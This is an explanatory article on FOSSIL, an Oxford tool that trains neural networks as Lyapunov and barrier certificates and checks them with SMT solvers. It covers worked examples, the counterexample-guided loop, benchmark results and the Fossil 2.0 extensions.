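# FOSSIL: neural-network certificates of stability and safety from the Oxford Control and Verification Group

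## Stability, safety and the functions that prove them

FOSSIL is a software tool that searches for mathematical proofs about dynamical systems, which are systems that change over time, such as a motorised pendulum or a vehicle under automatic control. It comes from the Oxford Control and Verification group (OXCAV), which Alessandro Abate leads in the University of Oxford's Department of Computer Science. The group works on safe AI and the formal verification of dynamical systems.

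A user supplies the equations of motion and the property to prove. FOSSIL trains a small neural network as a candidate proof, and a logic solver then either confirms the candidate over the whole region of interest or returns a state where it fails. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2026) write in *Fossil 2.0* that the tool arose from a concern that the established method, sum-of-squares optimisation, was effective but gave no formal guarantee, which matters for safety-critical systems.

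### Systems, and why simulation is not enough

The state x of a system is a list of real numbers, for example the angle and speed of a pendulum. The rule for how it changes is a differential equation

x' = f(x),

where x' is the rate of change and f, the vector field, assigns a velocity to every state. The path that the state follows from a given start is a trajectory. An equilibrium is a state where f(x) = 0, so a system that starts there stays there. Shifting the coordinates puts it at the origin.

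An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if trajectories that start near it stay near it and converge to it. A system is safe if no trajectory from a given set of initial states ever enters a given set of unsafe states. Both properties concern infinitely many trajectories over unlimited time.

Simulating a system from a sample of starting states can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out, because infinitely many starting states remain untested and every simulation stops at some finite time. The number of simulations needed to cover the state space densely also grows exponentially with the system's dimension. A grid with 100 values per coordinate has 10,000 points for a two-dimensional system and 10¹⁶ for an eight-dimensional one. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, give this exponential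 growth as the drawback of simulation-based methods.

### Lyapunov functions

A certificate gets around the problem by replacing trajectories with a single function of the state. The trick is that one can compute how fast a function V changes along a trajectory without knowing the trajectory. The rate is the Lie derivative,

V'(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x),

the gradient of V multiplied by the vector field. It needs only V and f.

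A Lyapunov function, the certificate for stability, satisfies three conditions on a domain D around the origin:

- V(0) = 0;
- V(x) > 0 at every other state in D;
- V'(x) < 0 at every other state in D.

One can think of V as an energy that the system keeps losing. V is continuous and positive on any small sphere around the origin inside D, so its smallest value there, m, is above zero. Close enough to the origin, V is below m, because V is continuous and is zero at the origin. A trajectory that starts that close can never reach the sphere, since V would have to rise to m and V only falls. So trajectories that start near the origin stay near it, which makes the origin stable.

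Trajectories also converge to the origin. Along a trajectory, V keeps falling but cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit. If that limit were positive, the trajectory would stay at least a fixed distance from the origin, in a region where V' is at most −k for some k > 0. V would then fall by at least k per unit of time and eventually drop below zero, which is impossible. The limit is therefore zero, and because V is zero only at the origin, the trajectory must approach the origin.

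Here is a case small enough to do by hand, which FOSSIL's developers use as a benchmark under the name Poly2:

x' = −x³ + y
y' = −x − y

(x and y are now the two coordinates of the state.) Its only equilibrium is the origin. Take V = x² + y², the squared distance from the origin. The gradient is (2x, 2y), so

V' = 2x(−x³ + y) + 2y(−x − y) = −2x⁴ + 2xy − 2xy − 2y² = −2x⁴ − 2y².

The cross terms cancel, and the remaining expression is negative everywhere except at the origin. This proves stability without solving the equations. V also grows without bound in every direction, the extra condition that Liu and Fitzsimmons (2025), in *Symbolic Reduction for Formal Synthesis of Global Lyapunov Functions*, state for convergence from every starting point in the plane. Ahmed, Peruffo and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Sound Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions with SMT Solvers*, ran several programs on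 this system, and all returned multiples of the same function, such as 0.5x² + 0.5y².

### Where convergence is guaranteed

Often the conditions hold only on a bounded domain, or a solver can check them only there. Such a result does not give a guarantee for every initial state in the domain.

Suppose someone checks V = x² + y² for Poly2 only on the square where x and y both lie between −1/2 and 1/2. At the corner (1/2, 1/2), the first equation gives x' = −1/8 + 1/2 = 3/8, so the trajectory moves right and immediately leaves the square for a region that nobody checked. V is falling as this happens, which is possible because the corners lie outside the largest circle that fits inside the square. A different system, with the same equations inside the square but runaway behaviour outside it, would pass the same check, and its trajectory from that corner might never return.

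The guarantee covers a sublevel set, the set of states where V(x) ≤ β for some number β, if that set lies inside the domain. A trajectory that starts in such a set cannot leave, because V would have to rise above β. It therefore stays where the conditions hold and converges to the origin, which makes the set a region of attraction. The largest sublevel set that fits in the square is the disc of radius 1/2, with β = 1/4.

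Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, turn this into a stricter certificate for a given starting set. Some sublevel set of V must contain the starting set, and the Lyapunov conditions must hold throughout that sublevel set.

### Barrier functions

Safety requires neither an equilibrium nor convergence. Its certificate, a barrier function B, has to satisfy:

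- B(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state;
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state;
- B'(x) < 0 at every state where B(x) = 0.

On any trajectory from the initial set to the unsafe set, B would begin at or below zero and end above zero. Because B changes continuously, there would be a last moment at which it equals zero. B would be positive after that moment, so its rate of change at that moment could not be negative. The third condition requires it to be negative, so no such trajectory exists.

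For Poly2, let the system start anywhere within distance 1/2 of the origin, and let every state farther out than 2 be unsafe. The function B = x² + y² − 1 is at most −3/4 on the initial states and above 3 on the unsafe ones. Subtracting a constant does not change the derivative, so B' = −2x⁴ − 2y² as before. On the unit circle, where B = 0, this equals −2(x⁴ − x² + 1), which is never above −3/2. Trajectories can therefore cross that circle only inwards, so the system is safe.

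This B came directly from a Lyapunov function, but barrier functions generally have to meet weaker conditions. A Lyapunov function must decrease throughout its domain, while B may rise and fall freely away from its zero level. A system that circles forever without settling can still have a barrier function.

### When the system has an input

Many systems have an input u, such as the force from a motor, so that the equation becomes x' = f(x, u). A control barrier function keeps the first two barrier conditions and changes the third: for every state x with B(x) = 0 there exists a permitted input u such that

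∇B(x) · f(x, u) < 0.

(Much of the control literature flips the signs, so that B is positive on safe states.)

A variant of Poly2 that Edwards and colleagues use in their 2026 article has a control input u: x' = −x³ + y, y' = u. With the same B as above, B' = −2x⁴ + 2xy + 2yu. If the only permitted input is u = 0, the condition fails, since B' = 1/2 at x = y = 1/√2. If u may take any value between −√2 and √2, the condition holds, because u = −x − y stays within those limits on the unit circle and brings B' back to −2x⁴ − 2y². Substituting this u into the equations gives the closed-loop system, which is Poly2.

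A control barrier function proves that a suitable input exists at each state on the boundary, but does not specify which one. As Edwards and colleagues explain in their 2023 framework, an engineer still has to compute the input afterwards, for instance by solving an optimisation problem.

### Why certificates are hard to find

Checking V = x² + y² took one line, and finding it was easy only because the simplest guess worked. For linear systems, a quadratic function is always enough to prove stability. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (Abate, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) points out that there is no general construction for nonlinear systems, and *Global Lyapunov functions* (2024) says the same. Liu and Fitzsimmons added in 2025 that nobody knew whether any algorithm could decide stability for all polynomial systems, and that the conjectured answer was that none could. If a search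 fails, the system may be unstable, or the search may have covered the wrong functions.

Sum-of-squares optimisation has long been the standard approach for polynomial systems. A polynomial written as a sum of squares of other polynomials is never negative, so the method looks for a V such that both V and −V′ have that form. For Poly2, V = x² + y² and −V′ = 2(x²)² + 2y² both do. In general, one fixes the degree of V and leaves its coefficients open, and the search becomes a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation problem for which efficient solvers exist. However, those solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and a certificate's validity can depend on exact values.

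A small change to a Lyapunov function can invalidate it. If V for Poly2 is changed to 1.01x² + y², the cross terms no longer cancel, and V' = −2.02x⁴ + 0.02xy − 2y². At the point (0.004, 0.00002), V' is positive, at about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so V is no longer a Lyapunov function. A simulation would almost certainly miss so small a violation. Any mismatch between the two coefficients, however small, leaves such points near the origin.

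Ahmed and colleagues ran into the same problem far from the origin, with the system

x' = −x − 1.5x²y³
y' = −y³ + 0.5x³y².

Here V = x² + 3y² works on the whole plane, because the factor of exactly 3 makes two terms in x³y³ cancel. The numerical optimiser Gurobi returned roughly 1.0007x² + 2.9993y², which leaves a term of about −0.0027x³y³ in the derivative. This term is positive when x and y have opposite signs, and it outgrows the other terms when both are large. SOSTOOLS, the usual sum-of-squares software, returned 0.4707x² + 1.412y², which worked only within a radius of 68. A search in exact arithmetic found x²/3 + y², which is V/3 and so also works on the whole plane. People tidy up floating-point coefficients afterwards, but Liu and Fitzsimmons describe the practice as often ad hoc.

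Symbolic methods avoid rounding by calculating exactly, but the user normally has to supply a template, a formula with blank coefficients such as ax² + bxy + cy². The search fails if no choice of coefficients works. Abate and colleagues use the system x' = −x + xy, y' = −y as a test. Every trajectory converges to the origin, yet no polynomial of any degree is a Lyapunov function for it on the whole plane. FOSSIL's templates are neural networks, which can take many shapes without the user having to guess a formula.

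### Asking a solver for a counterexample

The remaining step is to check a candidate at every state in the domain, using an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. An ordinary satisfiability solver takes a formula in true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none, in which case it returns "unsatisfiable". An SMT solver does the same for richer formulas, including inequalities between real numbers.

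Z3, the solver that Ahmed and colleagues used, handles polynomials exactly. For example, it can store √2 as the polynomial x² − 2 together with two fractions that have only that root between them. Another solver, dReal, also handles sines and exponentials, but it allows a small numerical tolerance.

The statement to prove is "for every x in D other than the origin, V(x) > 0 and V'(x) < 0". Large formulas that begin with "for every" are hard for solvers, so Abate and colleagues submit the negation, that some x in D other than the origin has V(x) ≤ 0 or V'(x) ≥ 0. If no such x exists, the original statement is true. The solver now searches for a single point, and this search splits into two smaller ones, one for each inequality.

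The solver also helps when a candidate is wrong, because it returns a state where the candidate fails. For 1.01x² + y², that state could be (0.004, 0.00002). The person or program that proposed the function can then use this state to correct the function.

The check works the same way when the candidate is a neural network, because a network is also a formula. In the 2023 paper, Edwards and colleagues give the example of a network with two neurons, tanh(2 − 2x) − 3 tanh(1 − x) + 3/2. The solver searches for an x ≥ 0 where this function is negative and returns "unsatisfiable", which proves that the network is never negative for x ≥ 0.

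## 2020 to 2021: neural candidates, solver checks and FOSSIL 1.0

FOSSIL uses a loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). A learner proposes a function that meets the conditions at a finite set of sample states. A verifier then searches the whole domain for a state where the function fails. If it finds one, that state is added to the samples and the learner proposes a new function. If it proves that no such state exists, the function is a certificate. The certificate's correctness depends only on the verifier, so the learner can use fast, inexact arithmetic, and a bad candidate only leads to another round.

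### Two earlier versions of the loop

The learner that Ahmed and colleagues built in 2020 filled in the coefficients of a polynomial template. At any one state, both Lyapunov conditions are linear in those coefficients, which makes the learner's problem easy. Take the system from the previous section that has no polynomial Lyapunov function on the whole plane,

x' = −x + xy
y' = −y,

and the template V = ax² + cy². At the state (10, 2), V' = 200a − 8c, so this one counterexample rules out every c below 25a. On random linear systems with ten dimensions, the version with Gurobi as learner took 18 rounds and 41 seconds on average, though 5 runs in 100 hit the three-minute limit.

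The method still needed a template of fixed degree, and Z3 restricted it to polynomial systems. It required only V' ≤ 0, which is enough to prove that trajectories stay near the equilibrium but not that they converge to it. Ahmed and colleagues said they wanted to try a neural network as the learner next.

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) had already taken that step in 2019. Its method trains a network with tanh activations (tanh is a smooth S-shaped function) to reduce the total violation of the Lyapunov conditions over the samples. It also trains a controller at the same time, starting from a standard design based on a linear approximation of the system. On four robot-control problems, the proven regions of attraction were 300% to 600% larger than those of the standard design. Training took 26 seconds for an inverted pendulum and 6,000 seconds for a two-link balancing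 robot.

Chang and colleagues used dReal as the verifier because tanh is not a polynomial. They left a small ball around the equilibrium out of the check to avoid numerical trouble, so the proof did not cover that ball. In two of the four problems, they also loosened the conditions slightly so that dReal could finish.

### A network shaped for the Lyapunov conditions

Abate and colleagues kept the neural network and went back to Z3, whose exact arithmetic can handle states arbitrarily close to the equilibrium.

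A neuron normally computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and applies an activation function. Abate and colleagues removed the biases and used squaring as the activation. Since 0² = 0, the network's output at the origin is zero whatever its weights, so V(0) = 0 needs no training and no check. Their smallest network has two neurons and four adjustable weights:

V = (w₁x + w₂y)² + (w₃x + w₄y)².

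This is a sum of squares, so V > 0 is nearly automatic as well. Most of the training effort goes into V'. The program computes V' at a sample by multiplying the network's weight matrices together to get the gradient, then multiplying the gradient by f.

The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the sum over all samples s of

LR(V'(s) + ε) + LR(−V(s) + ε),

where LR(p) is p if p ≥ 0 and ap if p < 0. This function is known as a leaky ReLU. The offset ε was 0.01 and a is a small positive number. With a = 0.001, the candidate x² + y² has a loss at (10, 2) of 192.01 for the derivative, which is +192 there, and about −0.10 for the value of V, which is 104. The violation dominates, so gradient descent corrects it first. Once a sample satisfies both conditions, the small negative terms still reward the network for satisfying them by a wider margin. Without them, training could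 stop with V' barely below zero at the samples, and the candidate would easily fail between them.

Z3 then searches separately for a violation of each condition. If both searches return "unsatisfiable", the proof is complete. Otherwise the program adds each counterexample to the samples, along with 20 random points near it. Abate and colleagues had found that training on a lone counterexample often corrected the network only at that point, and Z3 then returned another state close by. The extra points need not be counterexamples, and they cannot make the proof wrong because they affect only the next candidate.

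Nothing guarantees that the loop ends. Abate and colleagues stopped it after 100 rounds and gave the solver at most 30 seconds.

### The disc of radius 100

Their worked example is the system above, on the disc of radius 100 around the origin. It is simple enough to follow by hand with candidates of the form V = x² + cy², for which

V' = 2x²(y − 1) − 2cy².

Trouble can arise only where y > 1, because there the first term is positive.

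If the learner starts with c = 1, the solver might return (10, 2), where V' = 200 − 8 = 192. Fixing that state requires c > 25, so the learner might try c = 30. That candidate fails at (50, 2), which requires c > 625. A third candidate with c = 700 fails at (99, 2), which requires c > 2,450. With c = 2,500 no counterexample remains. The difference between y² and 4(y − 1) is (y − 2)², which is never negative, so 2,500y² is at least 10,000(y − 1). For y > 1, x² is below 10,000, so V' is negative.

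The same argument on a disc of radius r gives c = r²/4, and checking the state on the edge with y = 2 shows that c must be at least r²/4 − 1. Adding a term in xy would not help, because the system is unchanged when x changes sign. The coefficient has to be about 25 for radius 10, about 2,500 for radius 100 and about 62,500 for radius 500, so training has to find more lopsided functions as the domain grows.

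The resulting guarantee of convergence covers only part of the disc. The largest sublevel set of x² + 2,500y² that fits inside it is an ellipse that reaches 100 in the x direction and only 2 in the y direction.

The two-neuron network can represent this function exactly, with weights 1, 0, 0 and 50. In the run, Z3 rejected the first two candidates, returning a counterexample for each, and proved the third.

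### Larger networks and larger domains

Abate and colleagues repeated the experiment with different radii and network sizes. Some of the times, in seconds, were:

| Radius | 2 neurons | 10 neurons | 50 neurons | 200 neurons | Two layers (10 and 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 1.63 | 11.41 | 2.28 |
| 100 | 3.68 | 3.03 | 11.46 | 119.40 | 222.12 |
| 200 | 48.17 | 53.17 | 30.89 | 301.71 | timeout |
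| 500 | timeout | 72.09 | 12.01 | 371.65 | timeout |

With two neurons at radius 500, training timed out even though the network could represent a suitable function, x² + 62,500y². Two neurons in a single layer of squares can already represent every quadratic in x and y that is never negative, so adding neurons to that layer does not add any functions. The extra neurons evidently made the search easier.

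Two-layer networks give a richer class of functions but performed badly. Of the five tested, only the one in the table finished at radius 100, and none finished at 200 or 500. Squaring twice makes V a polynomial of degree four and V' one of degree five, compared with degrees two and three for a single layer, so Z3 has a harder formula to decide.

Abate and colleagues then compared their method with three others on four systems, none of which has a polynomial Lyapunov function on the whole space. They focused on states with no negative coordinates. The table gives the largest radius each method covered, with the total time in brackets.

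| System | Neural network with Z3 | Neural Lyapunov Control | Template method | SOSTOOLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x' = −x + xy, y' = −y | 500 (12.0 s) | 1 (6.3 s) | 1 (0.2 s) | 800 (6.7 s) |
| x' = −x + 2x²y, y' = −y | 100 (0.3 s) | 1 (5.5 s) | 1 (0.3 s) | 25 (7.8 s) |
| x' = −x, y' = −2y + 0.1xy² + z, z' = −z − 1.5y | 1,000 (0.3 s) | 1 (54.1 s) | 1 (2.2 s) | check timed out |
| x' = −3x − 0.1xy³, y' = −y + z, z' = −z | 1,000 (33.3 s) | 1 (37.8 s) | 1 (0.4 s) | check timed out |

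Neural Lyapunov Control also left out a ball of radius 0.1 around the origin. SOSTOOLS did best on the first system, with a radius of 800. That figure is as trustworthy as the others because Abate and colleagues checked the SOSTOOLS functions with Z3. On the last two systems, the coefficients of those functions varied so much in size that Z3 ran out of time.

The template method's radius of 1 on the first system cannot be due to a lack of suitable functions, since its template includes x² + 2,500y². The neural method's advantage there comes from how it searches. The times are hard to compare because the methods worked on domains of very different sizes. In the third system, z' is negative when z = 0 and y is positive, so trajectories leave the region of non-negative coordinates, and a check restricted to that region would not be enough to prove convergence.

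### From stability to safety

In *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020) adapted the loop to barrier functions. Their loss has three parts, one for each barrier condition.

The derivative condition applies only where B = 0, and a random sample almost never has B exactly zero. Peruffo and colleagues therefore trained on a belt of states around the zero level. Their first version penalised samples in the belt where B' had the wrong sign, but training could lower the loss by moving the belt away from the samples. They replaced the penalty with a reward for samples in the belt where B' is negative, capped so that it could not dominate the other two parts of the loss.

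The derivative condition is also the slow one for the solver, so the verifier checks the conditions on the initial and unsafe sets first and moves on to the derivative only if both pass. If the derivative query times out, the solver tries again with |B| < 0.05 in place of B = 0. A state found this way may not be a true counterexample, but it still serves as a training sample. The program also improves each counterexample by generating points around it and moving them in the direction that makes the violation worse.

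Peruffo and colleagues tested the method on eight benchmarks, using a laptop with 8 GB of memory. They compared it with SOSTOOLS and with an earlier neural method that checks its candidate only once, after training.

| Benchmark (dimensions) | Training | Checking | Rounds | Earlier neural method, training + checking | SOSTOOLS candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux (2) | 27.2 s | 0.04 s | 1 | 54.9 + 20.8 s | none found |
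| Exponential (2) | 13.9 s | 0.01 s | 2 | 234.0 + 11.3 s | none found |
| Obstacle (3) | 19.6 s | 0.01 s | 1 | 3,165.3 + 1,003.3 s | none found |
| Polynomial (2) | 64.3 s | 0.02 s | 2 | 1,731.0 + 635.3 s | Z3 refuted it |
| Hybrid (2) | 9.0 s | 15.5 s | 8 | not applicable | Z3 proved it |
| Linear (4) | 76.8 s | 0.17 s | 2 | not run | Z3 timed out |
| Linear (6) | 74.9 s | 1.30 s | 2 | not run | Z3 timed out |
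| Linear (8) | 95.8 s | 74.6 s | 2 | not run | Z3 timed out |

The obstacle benchmark models an aircraft whose state is its position and heading as it steers around a fixed obstacle. The new method started from 500 samples, while the earlier one spread about two million evenly over the state space, which probably explains most of the difference in training time. The earlier method's checking times come from its own paper and were measured on much faster hardware, so the comparison if anything understates the gain. The exponential benchmark contains e⁻ˣ and sin²x, so it needed dReal. The system in the hybrid benchmark follows different equations for x < 0 and x ≥ 0.

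Results were also repeatable. Over 100 runs with different random samples, the loop found a certificate for every benchmark. The number of rounds varied most for the hybrid system, from 1 to 10.

The high-dimensional results are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. The three systems are linear, and the networks had two neurons with linear activations, so each certificate is just a flat boundary between the initial and unsafe states. As printed, the domain is also a ball of radius 4 around the origin, but the unsafe ball in eight dimensions is centred at (−2, …, −2), about 5.7 from the origin, and lies entirely outside the domain. No trajectory that stays in the domain could reach it, whatever the dynamics. The six-dimensional benchmark has the same problem.

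Peruffo and colleagues also give the derivative condition as B' ≤ 0 where B = 0, which is slightly too weak. For example, suppose x' = 1 and B = x³, with an initial state at −1 and an unsafe state at 1. All three conditions hold, because B is −1 at the initial state and 1 at the unsafe state, and its derivative 3x² is zero at x = 0. But the trajectory still runs from −1 to 1. Requiring B' < 0 where B = 0 rules out this example, and FOSSIL's developers adopted that strict version.

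### FOSSIL 1.0

Abate, Ahmed, Edwards and colleagues combined the Lyapunov and barrier methods in one tool and presented it in their paper *FOSSIL* at HSCC, a conference on hybrid systems and control, in May 2021. A poster by Edwards, Abate and colleagues, *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions and Barrier Certificates*, describes the tool's four components: a learner, a translator, a verifier and a consolidator.

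The learner takes the equations, the domain, the samples and the user's choice of network, and passes on a trained network. For Lyapunov functions, the loss given in the poster adds up the violations of V > 0 and V' < 0 over the samples.

The translator turns the network into a formula that a solver can read. Suppose training on the radius-100 example ends with weights 1.02, 0, 0 and 51.3. The translator multiplies out the squares and obtains

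V = 1.0404x² + 2631.69y²
V' = −2.0808x² + 2.0808x²y − 5263.38y².

A computer stores each weight with finitely many digits, so the weight is exactly equal to a fraction and Z3 can treat the coefficients as exact. Rounding during training affects which function the learner proposes, but Z3 checks exactly the function it is given. This candidate passes because its second coefficient is about 2,530 times the first, and a ratio of 2,500 is enough.

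The verifier takes the formulas and returns either a proof or a single counterexample. If it returns a counterexample, the consolidator generates a batch of new samples from it by sampling nearby points and following the gradient towards a larger violation. Both techniques come from the barrier work.

In the radius-100 example, the second technique saves some rounds. For the candidate x² + y², the counterexample (10, 2) only requires c to be above 25. Following the gradient of V' from there to the edge of the disc leads to roughly (82, 58), where V' is about 750,000, and that state requires c to be above 113. The largest violation is not always the most useful one, though, since V' is far smaller at (99, 2) but that state requires c to be above 2,450.

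The poster's test case is a barrier function for a polynomial system whose initial and unsafe sets have irregular, non-convex shapes. The network had two hidden layers of 20 neurons with S-shaped sigmoid activations. FOSSIL found the certificate and proved it valid in two rounds, which took 60 seconds. The *FOSSIL* code came with interactive notebooks that let users try the tool and rerun its benchmarks.

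In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) divides this line of research into proof rules, which encode a requirement, and certificates, which satisfy the rules. In those terms, FOSSIL 1.0 had one rule for stability and one for safety. Both applied only to differential equations that the user supplied in full, so a user whose system had inputs had to design the controller first.

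## 2023 to 2024: Fossil 2.0 adds properties and learns controllers

Edwards and colleagues presented Fossil 2.0 at HSCC in May 2024. The new version proves seven properties instead of two, and for a system with inputs it trains a controller alongside the certificate. It also accepts discrete-time systems and adds a third solver, CVC5, to Z3 and dReal. The theory comes from the framework paper the same three researchers first released in 2023.

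### The seven properties

| Property | What every trajectory has to do | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Converge to the equilibrium, from some starting set that the user does not choose | Lyapunov function |
| Region of attraction | Converge from every state in a set that the user chooses | Lyapunov function with a sublevel set that contains the chosen set |
| Safety | Never enter the unsafe set | Barrier function |
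| Stable while avoid | Converge from the chosen set and never enter the unsafe set | Region-of-attraction certificate plus a barrier function |
| Reach while avoid | Enter a goal set in finite time without touching the unsafe set on the way | One function, described below |
| Reach and stay while avoid | Avoid the unsafe set and, from some finite time on, stay in a chosen final set | One function with an additional level β |
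| Reach-avoid-remain | Reach a chosen goal set safely, then never leave a larger final set around it | Reach-while-avoid function plus a barrier function |

For a region of attraction, FOSSIL uses samples to estimate the smallest sublevel set that contains the user's starting set. The solver then checks the certificate's conditions for that sublevel set.

The last two properties differ in who chooses the goal set. For reach and stay while avoid, the user gives only the final set. FOSSIL proves the conditions that do not involve β, then searches for a β that satisfies the rest. The goal is the set of states in the final set where the function is at most β. For reach-avoid-remain, the user gives both sets. The barrier function's initial set is the goal, and its unsafe set is the edge of the final set. Edwards and colleagues keep the two functions separate because two simple networks are easier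 to train than one that does both jobs.

In discrete time, the state jumps from x to f(x) at each step. A Lyapunov function must satisfy V(f(x)) − V(x) < 0 instead of V'(x) < 0. Fossil 2.0 covers only stability and safety for these systems.

### Why the reach-while-avoid conditions are enough

Let S be a closed and bounded safe set, with everything outside it unsafe. The initial set and the goal set G both lie in its interior. The certificate is a smooth function V for which some number γ > 0 exists such that:

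- V(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state;
- V(x) > 0 at every state on the boundary of S;
- V'(x) ≤ −γ at every state in S, outside G, where V(x) ≤ 0.

Edwards and colleagues took these conditions and their proof from earlier work by Cees Verdier and Manuel Mazo. A trajectory starts with V at or below zero, and V falls at a rate of at least γ until the trajectory reaches G. During that time V stays at or below zero, so the trajectory cannot cross the boundary of S, where V is positive.

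The trajectory also cannot stay outside G forever. V is continuous and S is closed and bounded, so V has a smallest value m on S. After time t outside G, V is at most −γt, which would be below m once t exceeded −m/γ. The trajectory therefore enters G by time −m/γ.

Poly2 is an example, with the disc of radius 2 as the safe set, the disc of radius 1/2 as the initial set and the disc of radius 1/4 as the goal. The function V = x² + y² − 1 is at most −3/4 on the initial set and equals 3 on the boundary of the safe set. Its derivative, −2x⁴ − 2y², is at most −1/128 in the part of the unit disc outside the goal, so γ = 1/128 works. V equals −15/16 on the edge of the goal, so it falls by at most 3/16 before a trajectory from the initial set arrives, which takes at most 24 units of time.

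The conditions do not restrict V' inside G, so a trajectory may pass through the goal, come out with V above zero and later enter the unsafe set. A user who needs the system to stay in the goal has to specify one of the last two properties in the table.

### Training a controller with the certificate

For a system x' = f(x, u), Fossil 2.0 trains a second network k that takes the state and returns the input. The solver checks the certificate for the closed-loop system x' = f(x, k(x)). In almost all the benchmarks k is linear, so each input is a weighted sum of the state's coordinates.

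The controller's weights already affect the certificate's loss, because V' depends on the velocity. Edwards and colleagues found that this was not enough when trajectories had to arrive somewhere, so they added a term to the loss. It is the average, over the samples d, of

(d · f(d)) / (‖d‖ ‖f(d)‖),

where f(d) is the closed-loop velocity at d. This is the cosine of the angle between the state and its velocity. It equals −1 when the system is heading straight for the origin and +1 when it is heading straight away. Training can therefore improve the controller even while the certificate is still poor, provided that the origin lies in the goal set.

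They tested the term on the six benchmarks that had inputs and a goal or final set to reach, with ten runs each. With the term, 96.67% of runs succeeded and took 7.14 seconds on average. Without it, 80% succeeded and took 10.64 seconds.

The cosine term is only a rough guide because it rewards needlessly large inputs. In the variant of Poly2 with y' = u, the velocity at (0, 1) is (1, u), so an input of −1 gives a cosine of −0.71 and an input of −10 gives −0.995. In the tool paper, Edwards and colleagues suggest that users could add a penalty on the size of the input.

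FOSSIL's certificate is an ordinary one for a system whose controller is already fixed, so the Fossil 2.0 paper does not call it a "control certificate". If an engineer changes the controller, the proof no longer applies, whereas a control barrier function would still leave a choice of inputs.

FOSSIL fixes the controller during verification so that the solver only has to find a state that violates the certificate's conditions. To refute a control barrier function, the solver would have to find a state at which every permitted input fails, and Edwards and colleagues expect such queries to scale poorly. They do not think either approach is better in general.

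They also compared a learned controller with a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard linear design, on a pendulum that had to reach and stay in a small box. All ten runs succeeded with each controller, taking 1.23 seconds on average with the learned one and 4.45 seconds with the LQR. The shorter time does not mean the learned controller is better at controlling the pendulum, because FOSSIL looks for any controller that satisfies the property, while an LQR minimises a cost.

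### A first configuration that cannot succeed

Users can run Fossil 2.0 from the command line with a short text file. The first example in the tool paper asks for a Lyapunov function for

x' = y − x³
y' = −x,

which is Poly2 without its damping term, −y. The file numbers the coordinates from zero, so x0 is x and x1 is y.

| Setting | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `N_VARS: 2` | The state has two coordinates |
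| `SYSTEM: [x1 - x0**3, -x0]` | The equations |
| `CERTIFICATE: Lyapunov` | The kind of proof |
| `TIME_DOMAIN: CONTINUOUS` | Differential equations, not discrete steps |
| `XD: Sphere([0,0], 1.0)`, under `DOMAINS` | Check the disc of radius 1 |
| `XD: 1000`, under `N_DATA` | Start with 1,000 samples from it |
| `N_HIDDEN_NEURONS: [5]` | One layer of five neurons |
| `ACTIVATION: [SQUARE]` | Each neuron squares its weighted sum |
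| `VERIFIER: Z3` | The solver |

No choice of weights can make this work. The network has no biases, so it can only produce quadratics of the form V = ax² + 2bxy + cy², for which

V' = −2bx² + 2(a − c)xy + 2by² − 2ax⁴ − 2bx³y.

Close to the origin, the second-order terms outweigh the fourth-order ones. If b is not zero, x² and y² have coefficients of opposite sign, so V' is positive along one of the axes. If b is zero and a differs from c, the xy term makes V' positive in two of the four quadrants. The remaining candidates are multiples of x² + y², whose derivative, −2ax⁴, is zero wherever x = 0, for example at (0, 1/2). A Lyapunov function must decrease strictly there, so Z3 can refute these candidates too.

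The system is nevertheless asymptotically stable. At (0, 1/2), x' = 1/2, so the trajectory leaves the line x = 0 immediately and x² + y² starts falling again. LaSalle's invariance principle turns this observation into a proof, but FOSSIL's stability rule does not use the principle.

A different template would work. On the same disc, V = x² + y² − ½xy³ is a Lyapunov function, with

V' = −2x⁴ + (3/2)x²y² − ½y⁴ + ½x³y³.

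The last term is at most ¼x²y² inside the disc, and −2x⁴ + (7/4)x²y² − ½y⁴ is negative everywhere except at the origin.

The template has to mix terms of different orders, so adding neurons or a second layer of squares would not help. Very close to the origin the system moves in circles, so the lowest-order terms of V have to be constant on each circle. Two layers of squares produce only fourth-order terms, so V would have to be a multiple of (x² + y²)², whose derivative is again zero wherever x = 0.

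Damping removes the problem. For Poly2, V = 3x² + 2xy + 2y² has the derivative −2x² − 2y² − 6x⁴ − 2x³y, and V remains valid on the unit disc despite small errors in the weights. The benchmark list of Edwards and colleagues includes a similar system with y' = −x − 1.73y. On that system, a layer of four neurons with square activations succeeded in all ten runs for both reach-while-avoid and reach-and-stay-while-avoid.

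The 2026 journal paper by Edwards and colleagues repeats the undamped example unchanged. The *FOSSIL* README uses the version with y' = u, where the controller can supply the damping. Its network has a layer of sigmoids followed by a layer of squares. An ordinary sigmoid equals 1/2 at zero, so unlike squares alone, this template does not automatically give V(0) = 0.

By default, FOSSIL stops after ten unsuccessful rounds. If a run fails, the user should try another template before drawing conclusions about the system.

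### Adding new models and properties

The command line accepts only boxes, balls, and balls with a smaller ball removed from the middle. Users who need other shapes can call FOSSIL from Python and supply a formula for the set and a function that draws samples from it.

A Python user writes the system's equations twice, once for the training software and once for the solver. If the two versions differ by mistake, training uses the wrong system and will probably go poorly, but a certificate that passes is still correct for the equations given to the solver.

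Users can also add their own properties by supplying a loss function for training a new certificate and its negated conditions for the solver. An error in the loss only makes the search harder, but an error in the conditions can lead FOSSIL to accept a function that does not prove the intended property.

### Results on the benchmarks

Edwards and colleagues compared the two versions on four systems from the first release, using the same network for both. They ran each version ten times per system and averaged the times of the successful runs.

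| Benchmark | Property | FOSSIL 1.0 | Fossil 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NonPoly0 | Stability | 0.21 s, 100% | 0.16 s, 100% |
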